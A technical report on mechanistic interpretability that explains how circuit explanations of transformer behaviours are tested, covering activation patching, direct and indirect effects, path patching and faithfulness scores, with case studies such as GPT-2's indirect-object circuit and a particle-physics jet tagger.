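# Short routes and broad sets of attention heads as circuit explanations of a model behaviour

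## What a circuit explanation claims

A circuit explanation names the parts of a neural network that produce one of its behaviours. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as finishing a sentence with the right person's name, and the parts usually make up a small share of the network. Circuit explanations are part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs by studying its internals. Most of them concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and most of the parts they name are attention heads, which copy information from some positions in a text to others.

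Published explanations differ widely in how many heads they need. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, picks the right one of two names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the choice directly, rather than through other heads, but the published circuit for this behaviour has 26 heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models of three to four billion parameters label a new sentence after a dozen labelled examples. They count about ninety heads for a single step of that process, and the model can do without any one of them. The number of heads needed for the same behaviour can also vary with model size. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's earlier yes or no affects its later answers. The ten top-ranked heads account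 for the whole effect in the smallest models, but only 28 to 40% of it in models of 70 to 72 billion parameters. Ten heads picked at random account for almost none of it in any of the models.

All of these counts rest on interventions inside the models, and none is obviously wrong. They differ because "these heads explain the behaviour" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports the claim in one sense may not settle whether it holds in the others.

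### From a prompt to a margin

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next token should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the one giving the drink.

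Inside the model each token starts as a vector, and a stack of layers then updates it. A layer has two parts, a group of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is a small network that works on each position separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

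$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a_i^l$ is what the heads add and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP adds. Nothing overwrites the old vector. The running sum $h_i$ is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. They also showed that the attention term splits exactly into one summand per head, so the heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up.

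Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a head writes stays in it unless a later component cancels it. A signal that enters at layer 3 can therefore reach the output directly, through a head at layer 7 and then another at layer 9, or by both routes at once.

An attention head copies information in two steps. It first computes a weight for each position up to the current one by comparing the current position's query vector with that position's key vector. It then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. The model makes its prediction at the final "to", but "Mary" appears several words earlier, so at least one head must move information from there to the final position. Circuit work on this task therefore focuses mainly on heads.

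At the last layer a matrix converts the final position's stream into logits. Most studies then reduce the behaviour to one number, the margin:

$$\text{margin} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \log \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}.$$

Over more than 100,000 prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in GPT-2 small, and the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. A margin of this size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

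The margin is convenient because anything that raises both names equally cancels out. But this also means that an explanation of the margin covers only how the model chooses between Mary and John, not why it predicts a name at all. In that experiment, the average probability of the right name was only 49%, so about half the probability went to other words.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

Researchers look for the parts of the model that determine this choice by comparing two nearly identical prompts. The clean prompt is the one above. For the corrupted prompt, Tigges and colleagues change one word: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The correct answer is then "John", and the margin changes sign. The store, the drink, the grammar and the need for a name to come next are the same in both prompts, so a head that responds only to these features behaves the same way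 in both runs, and the comparison does not identify it.

The choice of corruption determines what the experiment can find. The one-word change above alters both which name is right and where that name stands, since "John" comes first in the sentence and "Mary" second. If the two opening names are swapped as well ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), the right name is again the second one, so patching picks up the parts that track the name and misses those that track its position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several such corruptions for this task. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the sentence, which removes the repeated name that makes the task solvable. A circuit found with one corruption explains that contrast and may leave out heads that another contrast would have revealed.

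### Restoring and removing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, activation patching, as three runs on the pair of prompts. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, the vectors that its components output, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. In the third run, the researcher repeats one of these runs but replaces one component's activation with its value from the other, lets the rest of the network run normally, and measures the margin.

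Patching can either restore or remove an activation. Restoring means running the corrupted prompt and inserting an activation from the clean run. Suppose the clean margin is +3, the corrupted margin is −3, and restoring one head's output raises the corrupted margin to 0. That output was enough to recover half of the difference while everything else stayed corrupted, so the result bears on sufficiency. Removing means running the clean prompt and taking an activation out. If the margin falls, the model was relying on that activation, which bears on necessity.

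The removed activation must be replaced with a reference value, and the choice of value matters too. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, probably because later components depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They used the mean over the three-name prompts, which removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name appeared, while keeping what the prompts share, such as the fact that it was a name.

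Restoring a component and removing it can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In the first, a component C produces the right output only if both A and B are working. Restoring A alone does nothing, since B is still corrupted, while removing either A or B breaks the behaviour. In the second, C needs only one of the two. Restoring A alone is then enough, and removing A alone changes nothing because B still works. Real models contain something close to the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that they thought were copying the name to the output, the margin dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Anyone who had run only that test would have concluded that the name-copying heads hardly matter.

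Restoring can also mislead, which matters for late heads. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in an early layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone fully recovers the behaviour, even though the head is also part of the mechanism. The neuron's saved activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so patching it in also restores the head's effect.

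Both operations can also be applied to a set of components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that one can then test whether a set suffices in two different ways, by restoring the set in a corrupted run or by removing everything outside it in a clean run. When the set is restored, the patched-in clean signal can also flow through components outside it. Removing everything else blocks those paths, so it is the more demanding test.

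### What counts as one part

A transformer can be viewed as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge between two nodes wherever the later one takes the earlier one's output as input. A circuit is a subset of the nodes or edges proposed as the explanation of a behaviour. Definitions differ on whether that subset must be minimal. Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that matches the model's behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the performance, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the method. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest possible set.

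Whether a circuit counts as small depends on the unit used to measure it. The circuit described by Wang and colleagues has 26 heads, which is 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. The paper counts a head at each token position as a separate unit, and by that measure the circuit is 1.1% of the model.

Counting by position can matter because a head may do something useful at the second "John" and nothing relevant elsewhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that adding up an edge's scores over all positions lets positive and negative scores cancel. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, preventing this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top-ranked 1% of edges, while resampling the data alone changed 3.9%. On a second common task, where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, keeping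 positions separate gave circuits that matched the model about as well with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Edges are much finer units than nodes. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that including a node amounts to including all of its outgoing edges. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts 156 nodes (144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 32,491 edges in its graph for the indirect-object task. For one conventionally trained model on this task, a circuit of 512 edges (under 2% of the total) was enough to reproduce 70% of the model's behaviour, but reproducing 95% required 16,000 edges (about half).

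Edge counts also depend on decisions that aren't visible in the total. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) writes out an earlier hand-made circuit for the year task as 262 edges, after splitting each head into its query, key and value inputs. Including every connection to certain queries would have more than doubled the total, so the paper included only some of those connections.

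*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, can score either whole heads and MLPs or each channel and neuron inside them. Counting these smaller units may make a circuit look larger or smaller, depending on the component. In GPT-2's first layer, the year-task circuit in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) keeps 3 of 12 heads (25%), 144 of 768 attention channels (19%) and 895 of 3,072 MLP neurons (29%).

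A test of a circuit can mislead if it uses a different unit from the one used to find the circuit. Miller and colleagues observe that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by its nodes, so connections outside their diagram stayed active during the test. In a simple copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

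Head counts also tend to obscure the role of the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in their main experiments, so their 26 heads perform the task with the MLPs still running. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model failed at the task.

### Where a signal starts, what transmits it and what writes the answer

This report covers two kinds of circuit explanation, short routes and broad sets of heads. A short route is a path from the relevant input to the output through one or a few specific heads. For the running prompt, one such explanation is that a head in layer 9 attends from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copies that name into the prediction. Wang and colleagues call such heads name movers, and they supported this description by checking that the heads copy names in general. A short route describes what certain heads do, but not how much of the margin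 comes through other paths.

A broad head set is a group of many heads, often in late layers, that together transmit most of the signal. The claim is about how much the group transmits, and the individual heads may have no distinct roles. Gao and Gao removed twenty of their ninety heads together and the margin fell by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers made no difference. The largest loss from removing any single one of the ninety was 0.09. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) similarly advises treating its lists of heads that retrieve information from a long text as groups, without assuming that each head matters individually. Some cases are intermediate. In one model in *The Key Handoff* (2026), eight heads transmit 69% of a lookup effect and the rest is spread over the other heads.

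Both kinds of explanation are easy to summarise as "these heads are responsible", but that phrase can mean three different things: that the signal starts in these heads, that they transmit it, or that they write the answer into the logits.

In the indirect-object circuit, different heads do each of these jobs. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first and, with some helper heads, write into the stream that this name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads copy that information to the final position, where it lowers the name movers' attention to John. The name movers then attend mostly to Mary and write her name as the answer.

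An intervention at any of these stages can have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues altered the information about the repeated name's position at the heads where it starts, the drop in the margin was at least 88% as large as when they altered it at the S-inhibition heads. Both interventions measure the same signal at successive points, so adding their effects would count it twice.

Gao and Gao's case shows that heads can write little of an answer directly and still transmit much of it. When they replaced the query sentence with one of the opposite class, the margin moved by −1.33 nats. The heads of the last six layers wrote −1.12 of that, while the layers that contain most of the ninety heads wrote only −0.36, and the late MLPs offset the change by +0.25. Ranking components by what they write directly would understate the effect of the ninety heads. In a related experiment, patching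 the outputs of just twenty of them carried about 60% of the difference between two prompts, mostly through later components. Gao and Gao call these heads the source of the answer, which is true at the final position, but the labels that the heads copy were already present at earlier tokens.

A carrier is a component whose output contains the signal where it is measured, whether or not the signal began there. The model doesn't necessarily use the signal that a component carries. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) separates three questions: whether a head's output represents some piece of information, whether restoring the head should raise the probability of the right answer, and whether removing a growing set of such heads changes the model's behaviour.

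The distinction is easiest to miss with late heads. A score for what a head writes directly to the logits may favour layers near the output, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* raises this possibility about its own method. Activation patching in two models also put the top ten heads in the upper layers, so the concentration doesn't seem to be an artefact of the score. But the "Nobel Peace" problem also affects patching, because a late head's clean activation already contains whatever earlier layers computed for it. The patching result is therefore good evidence that the late heads carry the signal, but little evidence of where the signal began. Finding its origin requires patching earlier components too, or building prompts that differ in only one of the candidate sources, as Wang and colleagues did when they changed the position of the repeated name separately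 from the name itself.

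## Direct effects and how a short route is measured

Activation patching measures how much a head affects the margin, but not the path by which it does so. Suppose a researcher replaces one head's output in a clean run and the margin falls by 2. The head may have been raising the logit for "Mary" directly, or it may only have been changing where a later head attends. A short route is a claim about the path from input to output, so testing it requires experiments that distinguish these cases.

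### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms "total effect", "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for splitting an effect by how it comes about. For example, a drug may prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, which makes blood pressure a mediator. The total effect is the whole change in stroke risk that the drug causes. The direct effect is the change that would remain if blood pressure stayed where it would have been without the drug. The indirect effect is the change that the shift in blood pressure would cause on its own. Nobody can observe one patient under all these conditions, so statisticians estimate the effects from groups. A researcher studying a neural network can create each condition by setting the values and running the model again.

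Let $c$ be a head's output on the clean prompt and $c'$ its output on the corrupted one. Let $l$ stand for the clean outputs of all later components, and $l'$ for what they output on the clean prompt once the head's output has changed to $c'$. Writing the margin $m$ as a function of both,

$$\text{total} = m(c, l) - m(c', l'),$$
$$\text{direct} = m(c, l) - m(c', l),$$
$$\text{indirect} = m(c, l) - m(c, l').$$

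Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect of a head, because all later components recompute their outputs after the patch. To measure the direct effect, the researcher must also freeze those components by overwriting their outputs with the saved clean values.

The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the margin fell by only 5% because the indirect effect offset most of the large direct effect.

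People also use "direct" in a different sense, to describe a short chain of named heads. One such chain runs from the S-inhibition heads through the name movers to the logits. This chain is easy to follow, but the S-inhibition heads affect the margin almost entirely through later heads, so their effect is indirect in the sense defined above.

Papers use "direct effect" and "indirect effect" loosely, so readers have to check what each experiment froze. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe plain activation patching as a measure of each component's direct effect, although it gives the total effect. They later freeze downstream attention, which produces a score much closer to a direct effect, but they label it IE, a common abbreviation for indirect effect.

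### Direct logit attribution

The direct effect has a cheap counterpart that needs no patching. The final residual stream at the last position is a sum,

$$h = e + \sum_k o_k,$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the last token and $o_k$ is what head or MLP $k$ added at that position. Before the model turns $h$ into logits, a normalisation step subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by a scale $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain and offset. All of this except the division by $\sigma$ is linear (strictly, affine, because of the offset). Elhage and colleagues point out that, up to this variable scale, one can merge the normalisation into the neighbouring weights. After the merge, the logits for "Mary" and "John" each come from multiplying $h/\sigma$ by a fixed vector. Subtracting the "John" vector from the "Mary" vector gives the answer direction $d$, and

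$$\text{margin} = \frac{d \cdot e}{\sigma} + \sum_k \frac{d \cdot o_k}{\sigma} + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. The term $d \cdot o_k / \sigma$ is the direct logit attribution of component $k$, the amount that it writes to the margin itself.

The embedding term comes from the word "to", which is the same in both prompts, so it can only reflect which words tend to follow "to". Any difference between the clean and corrupted margins must therefore come from heads and MLPs.

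A head's term splits further. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its attribution is too:

$$\frac{d \cdot o_k}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j A_j \, (d \cdot W_O W_V x_j).$$

Here $A_j$ is the head's attention to position $j$, $x_j$ is the head's input there, and $W_O W_V$ is the head's fixed map from input to output. A researcher can therefore check whether a name mover's contribution comes from the position of "Mary". If it does, the head copied something from that position, though earlier heads may have put it there.

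The split is exact for the run that produced $\sigma$, but $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream. Suppose a head writes 4 along the answer direction, everything else writes a total of 2, and $\sigma$ is 2. The margin is 3 and the head's attribution is 2, so removing the head should leave a margin of 1. But if removing it also shrinks $\sigma$ to 1.6, the margin ends at 1.25. This discrepancy is usually small for one head among hundreds, but it can become serious when a researcher removes many heads together.

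With $\sigma$ fixed, patching effects can be computed from attributions. The direct effect of swapping $c$ for $c'$ is $d \cdot (c - c')/\sigma$, the difference between the head's attributions in the two runs. The indirect effect is the sum of the resulting changes in all later components' attributions. The two add up exactly to the total effect. This is a useful check, since a head with a large total effect and a small attribution must be changing what some later component writes.

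### What attribution misses

An S-inhibition head may have an attribution close to zero, because its effect on the name movers' output is attributed to the name movers. The same is true of any head that triggers a behaviour through the output of other heads.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for an earlier head to affect a later one. It can change the later head's queries or keys, which determine where that head attends, or its values, which determine what it copies. Attribution does not include any of these effects in the earlier head's contribution. In the small attention-only models they studied, chains of value copying played little part. A second layer mainly added attention patterns that depended on the first layer's output.

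"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a thought experiment that separates an earlier head's influence on what later heads copy from its influence on where they attend. The model runs once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. The earlier head can no longer change where later heads attend, so any effect that disappears must have worked through their queries or keys.

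Attribution can also overstate a head's importance. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase earlier information by writing its negative into the stream. If an early head writes +2 towards "Mary" and a later component cancels it with −2, both get large attributions. Yet removing the early head may change nothing, because the later component then has nothing to cancel. Tan and colleagues plot head contributions on a long-context retrieval task and find a few strong heads per layer, mostly in the deeper layers. But they note that later layers may override what a head writes, so they rely on interventions to decide which heads are necessary.

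### Path patching

To find out whether an S-inhibition head really acts through a name mover, a researcher has to change only what passes between the two. Path patching does this with a sender, a receiver and four runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output in place. Freeze all other heads at their clean outputs, so that the change cannot reach the receiver through them. Record the query that the receiver now computes.
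4. Run the clean prompt once more with only that recorded query inserted at the receiver. Let the receiver and everything after it recompute, and measure the margin.

The drop in the last run is the sender's effect through the receiver's query. Recording the key or value instead tests the sender's effect through the one recorded. If the receiver is the logits, the third run already gives the sender's direct effect.

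Researchers usually build a route backwards. They first look for heads with a large direct effect, then treat those heads as receivers and search for their senders, and then for senders to those senders. Tan and colleagues automated this to decide which heads of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model should keep full attention and which could switch to an approximation that takes less compute. Each head's score depends on the larger of its effect as a receiver that writes to the output and its effect as a sender to such receivers. For long-context retrieval, the search found no new senders after about two rounds, which they take as evidence of a shallow circuit.

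Their hybrid model, which kept full attention in one head out of eight, also matched the performance of a design that kept full attention in one layer out of four. This supports the ranking of heads, but it is weaker evidence about the original circuit, because the team retrained the model after converting it and the converted heads could have taken on new functions.

Tan and colleagues froze later attention because later heads might otherwise compensate for the damage and hide a head's importance. The result therefore describes what passes along one connection when the other heads don't react. In normal use they do react, so a strong connection can coexist with a small total effect.

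### Frozen or recomputed MLPs

Path patching also requires a choice between freezing and recomputing the MLPs, which changes what counts as a direct effect. Suppose a head writes 1 unit of margin itself and a later MLP adds another 2 units in response to the head's output, so that corrupting the head removes 3 units in total. If the MLPs are frozen, the head's direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect is 2. If they are recomputed, the MLP's 2 units count as part of the path from head to logits, so the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is 0.

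Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs, so in their analysis a direct path may run through any number of MLPs as long as it avoids other heads. This makes sense for a circuit diagram made only of heads, where the MLPs are part of the connections. But the direct effect then no longer equals the difference in attribution and can be larger or smaller. Two papers can therefore report different direct effects for the same head without either being wrong. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, the late MLPs counteracted the heads, and in a case like that recomputing the MLPs may make a head's direct effect smaller.

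Some papers don't make clear whether the later MLPs are frozen or recomputed. Tan and colleagues write in one place that they freeze the downstream attention outputs, which would let the later MLPs recompute, and in another that all other components stay at their clean state, which would freeze the MLPs too. Reporting both versions would take little extra compute, since they need nearly the same runs, and the difference between them would show how much of a "direct" effect comes from the later MLPs.

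### Isolating a whole path

The four runs above isolate one connection. They don't show how the signal reached the sender, and the signal can spread through every later component after the receiver. In *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects), Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) instead follow a complete path from the input embedding to the logits.

Their method passes along only the change that the path itself causes. Take a path from the embedding $a$ through components $b$ and $c$ to the logits. Let $x$ be each component's input in the clean run, $f$ the function it computes, and $x'_a$ the corrupted input. Then

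$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a),$$
$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b),$$
$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c).$$

The last step adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream and recomputes the logits. The rest of each component's input stays clean, so $\Delta_b$ reaches only $c$. Setting $\Delta_a = -f_a(x_a)$ deletes the path instead of corrupting it. Patching the edge from $b$ to $c$ would be less specific, because the changed output of $c$ would also flow into all later components.

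The scores of separate paths don't have to add up to the total effect, because the components are not linear. In Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy circuits, for example, each path would get full credit in the circuit where C needs both inputs, and zero in the circuit where one input is enough.

The number of paths is a bigger practical problem. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths, without counting token positions. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the logits and extend only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that a complete path contributes at most as much as its final stretch. This assumption can fail when several earlier paths feed the same component with opposite signs, because their joint effect may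 be small even though each is large.

On the indirect-object task, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The two analyses agree almost completely on which components matter, but much less on how they connect. This disagreement matters for a short route because proposing one means claiming that components connect in a particular way.

Brunello and colleagues also entered their method in a public benchmark for circuit discovery. With corrupted inputs, it came close to the best result for GPT-2 small, scoring 2.24 against 2.30 for ordinary edge patching. On the larger Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.35 against 1.21, and they suspect that the search found too few edges for a model with so many more layers. The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so they scored each edge by summing the scores of its paths. The results therefore test the edges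 that the method finds, but not whether it isolates single paths.

### How much a few heads transmit

The studies above identify routes, but a reader also needs to know what share of the effect a route accounts for. *The Key Handoff* measures this for a two-step lookup. One story says that the ball belongs to Alice and asks where the ball is, so the model has to work out "Alice" and then find her location. The experimenters take the residual stream at the last token of this prompt and copy it into a second prompt, just before a particular attention layer. The second prompt has its own facts and places Alice in the garden. If the copied state contains "Alice" as a key for the lookup, the model's answer should shift towards "garden", even though the first story had her in the office. (The measurements below come from a version with letter codes and numbers in place of names and locations.)

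The models are hybrids, which replace most attention layers with recurrent layers that keep a running memory of the text. The decisive attention layer has 32 heads in each of the three models. The copied state can affect the answer by changing what these heads output, or it can bypass them along the residual stream. To measure the head route, the experimenters leave the second prompt's stream alone and give chosen heads the change in output that the transplant would have caused. To measure the bypass, they transplant the state but hold all 32 heads at their original outputs.

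The table gives the resulting shift in logits towards the predicted answer, relative to the average shift of two other candidates.

| What carries the change | Nemotron-H | Granite-H | Nemotron-3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transplanted state | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.18 |
| Top eight heads only | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Other 24 heads only | 0.22 | 0.52 | −0.14 |
| All 32 heads only | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
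| Bypass only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Whole state, top eight held fixed | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

The top eight heads carry 69% of the effect in Granite-H, 96% in Nemotron-3 Nano and practically all of it in Nemotron-H, with margins of error of several percentage points. The experimenters picked the heads on separate examples, and in every model these eight carried more of the effect than any random set of eight tested. Holding the heads at their outputs from the first prompt removed most of the effect, so the heads look up the answer among the facts of the second prompt and don't just pass on a result from the first.

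In Nemotron-H and Granite-H, a single run that combines the head route and the bypass reproduces the whole transplant with zero error, provided the head route includes all 32 heads rather than only the top eight. This is true by construction. The stream after an attention layer is the incoming stream plus the heads' outputs, so once both match the transplant, the rest of the model receives identical input. The zero error confirms that the experimenters split the effect correctly, but it doesn't measure the size of each part.

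Effects measured in separate runs don't necessarily add up to the total effect. In Nemotron-3 Nano, all 32 heads alone give 1.01 and the bypass alone gives 0.43. Their sum is 1.44, well above the true total of 1.18, because a later attention layer can use the key if the first one hasn't. For the same reason, the 96% for the top eight heads doesn't mean that only 4% depends on anything else. When the experimenters transplanted the whole state and held those eight heads fixed, 22% of the effect remained.

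These shares measure the route from the transplanted state through eight heads and then through everything after them. They are not direct effects in the strict sense, because everything after the attention layer recomputes. Tracing the route further back was less successful in Granite-H. Swapping the output of one earlier recurrent layer, so that it carried "Bob" instead of "Alice", produced 20% of the normal lookup for Bob. Only 7% came through the eight heads, while 14% remained when the experimenters held those heads fixed. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap, but *The Key Handoff* acknowledges an unexplained path around the heads.

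### A hard case from particle physics

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for a short route in a small transformer that predicts whether a top quark produced a jet, a spray of particles from a high-energy collision. The model has 16 heads in four layers, and L0H1 denotes head 1 in layer 0. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind, is 0.979, while guessing would give 0.5.

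The circuit consists of the six heads whose removal hurt performance most when each head's output was set to zero in turn. It starts at L0H1, with L0H2 as a weaker second source. Three heads in layer 1 relay the signal, and L3H3 in the last layer reads it out.

The "direct effects" behind this diagram are total effects, because Rai and Ganguly insert a head's clean output into a corrupted run and let everything downstream recompute. Two more attention blocks sit between the 16 heads and the classifier, so any effect a head has on the output passes through later attention. The scores are also hard to interpret. L0H1 gets +4.25, where +1 would mean full recovery of the clean result, and four of the other five heads get negative scores. Each score is divided by the gap between the average log-odds for a top quark in the clean runs (0.021) and in the corrupted runs (0.089). Such a small gap inflates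 the scores, and 4.25 corresponds to a shift of only about 0.29. In the normal model, the averages for the two kinds of jet differ by about 6. However, the signs of the scores stayed the same under a second way of corrupting the jets.

The arrows in the diagram have a similar weakness. Rai and Ganguly measure how far a later head's output moves when they restore an earlier head. L0H1 moves the layer-1 heads more than L0H2 does, which supports the ordering of the two sources. The measure doesn't show whether that movement changes the classification.

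They then switched off all heads outside a growing set, a keep-only test of the kind used for broad head sets. With only L0H1 left on, the model reached an AUC of 0.868, which is 88.6% of the full model's. Guessing would score 51% on this scale, so the 88.6% overstates how much this one head explains. Measured from chance, L0H1 recovers 77% of the model's performance, and random sets of six heads do equally well on average, at 0.869. Some of the 0.868 may not depend on heads at all, because a linear classifier trained on the model's particle embeddings, before any attention, reached 0.918.

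Adding L3H3, L1H0 and L0H2 raised the AUC slowly to 0.909. The fifth head, L1H3, then raised it to 0.947, and the sixth to 0.953. Rai and Ganguly conclude that L1H3 works properly only when the heads before it are present. This is plausible, but the jump can't establish it because they added the heads in only one order.

Their experiments on pairs of heads suggest a weaker dependence. By their figures, removing L1H3 lowers the log-odds by about 1.5 in the intact model and by about 1.06 once L0H1 is gone, so L1H3 keeps some 70% of its importance without its main source. Its dependence on L1H0, a head in the same layer, is more striking. Removing both heads lowers the log-odds by only 0.74, half as much as removing L1H3 alone. Much of the damage from removing L1H3 therefore seems to come from L1H0 running without it, so neither head has a fixed importance that a diagram could show.

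Rai and Ganguly state that they ran no true test of minimality, which would require a systematic search for removable parts. They compared their circuit with 200 random sets of six heads, and eight of those sets scored at least as well. If that rate holds for all 8,008 possible sets of six, about 320 would score at least as well as the published circuit.

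## Sufficiency and how a broad set of heads is measured

Rai and Ganguly switched off every head outside a growing set. This measured how much of the jet tagger's performance the set could produce without the other heads, rather than testing a route. Papers on broad head sets usually report this share of performance as a single percentage, which depends on how the researcher computes the score, what replaces the other heads, and which other sets serve as a comparison.

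### Two scores for faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average margin and $F(C)$ the average margin when only the circuit works normally. The simplest score is the difference

$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

where zero means a perfect match. Because this score is in nats, it means little without the size of the margin. A difference of 0.5 is small for a model with a margin of 3.56 and nearly everything for a model with a margin of 0.55.

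Normalised recovery puts different tasks on one scale:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{F(C) - F(\text{corrupted})}{F(M) - F(\text{corrupted})}.$$

A circuit's recovery is 0 if it does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts and 1 if it matches the model on clean ones. Suppose the clean margin is +3, the corrupted margin is −3 and the circuit alone reaches +2.4. The difference between the clean margin and the circuit's is 0.6, and the recovery is 5.4/6, or 90%. Dividing the circuit's margin by the model's clean margin would instead give 80%.

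Now suppose a second circuit reaches +4.2. Its recovery is 7.2/6, or 120%, because it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. The second circuit does better than the first on recovery, which rose from 90% to 120%, but worse on the difference from the full model, which doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. A recovery of 120% means that the circuit lacks components the model uses to lower the margin, so it shouldn't be read as a more than complete explanation of the behaviour.

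Some scores can't exceed 1. In *Failure by Interference*, a study of how language models close brackets in code, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) compute recovery from the correct token's logit divided by the largest logit. The full model ranks the correct token first on every clean prompt, so its ratio is always 1 and no circuit can score higher. They call a circuit faithful if its score averages at least 0.9.

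Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, compares all next-token probabilities instead of two logits:

$$f = 1 - \frac{KL}{KL_{\text{cut}}}.$$

$KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full model and the circuit, a measure of how far one's probability distribution is from the other's. $KL_{\text{cut}}$ is its value when every edge is cut. The divergence is never negative, so a circuit scores lower whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Errors in opposite directions also can't cancel, as they can when margins are averaged. If a circuit's margin is 1 nat too high on half the prompts and 1 nat too low on the rest, its average margin matches the model's even though it is wrong on every prompt.

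### Patching, removing and keeping a set

Researchers can test a set of heads by patching them together, removing them together or keeping only them. Gao and Gao patched twenty heads they call "readers", which attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of matching examples and copy them. They replaced the sentence in one labelled example with one of the opposite class, then moved only the readers' outputs from this changed prompt into the original run. This reproduced about 60% of the difference between the two runs in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3-3B (105% and 117% for two kinds of label) and about half in Llama-3.2-3B.

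Joint removal can reveal groups of heads that single-head tests miss. In Llama, Gao and Gao removed 288 upper-layer heads one at a time, and no removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. They then jointly removed the 24 heads that had seemed to lower the margin most, and the margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. They call the selected heads brakes because those heads write against the label the model saw most recently.

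Adding up single-head effects would not have predicted these results. In two layers of Qwen3-4B, removing all the heads that Gao and Gao had not yet named lowered the margin by 0.36 nats on one kind of label, while the heads' individual effects added up to a drop of only 0.01. Some of these heads raise the margin when removed alone, but not once their neighbours are gone.

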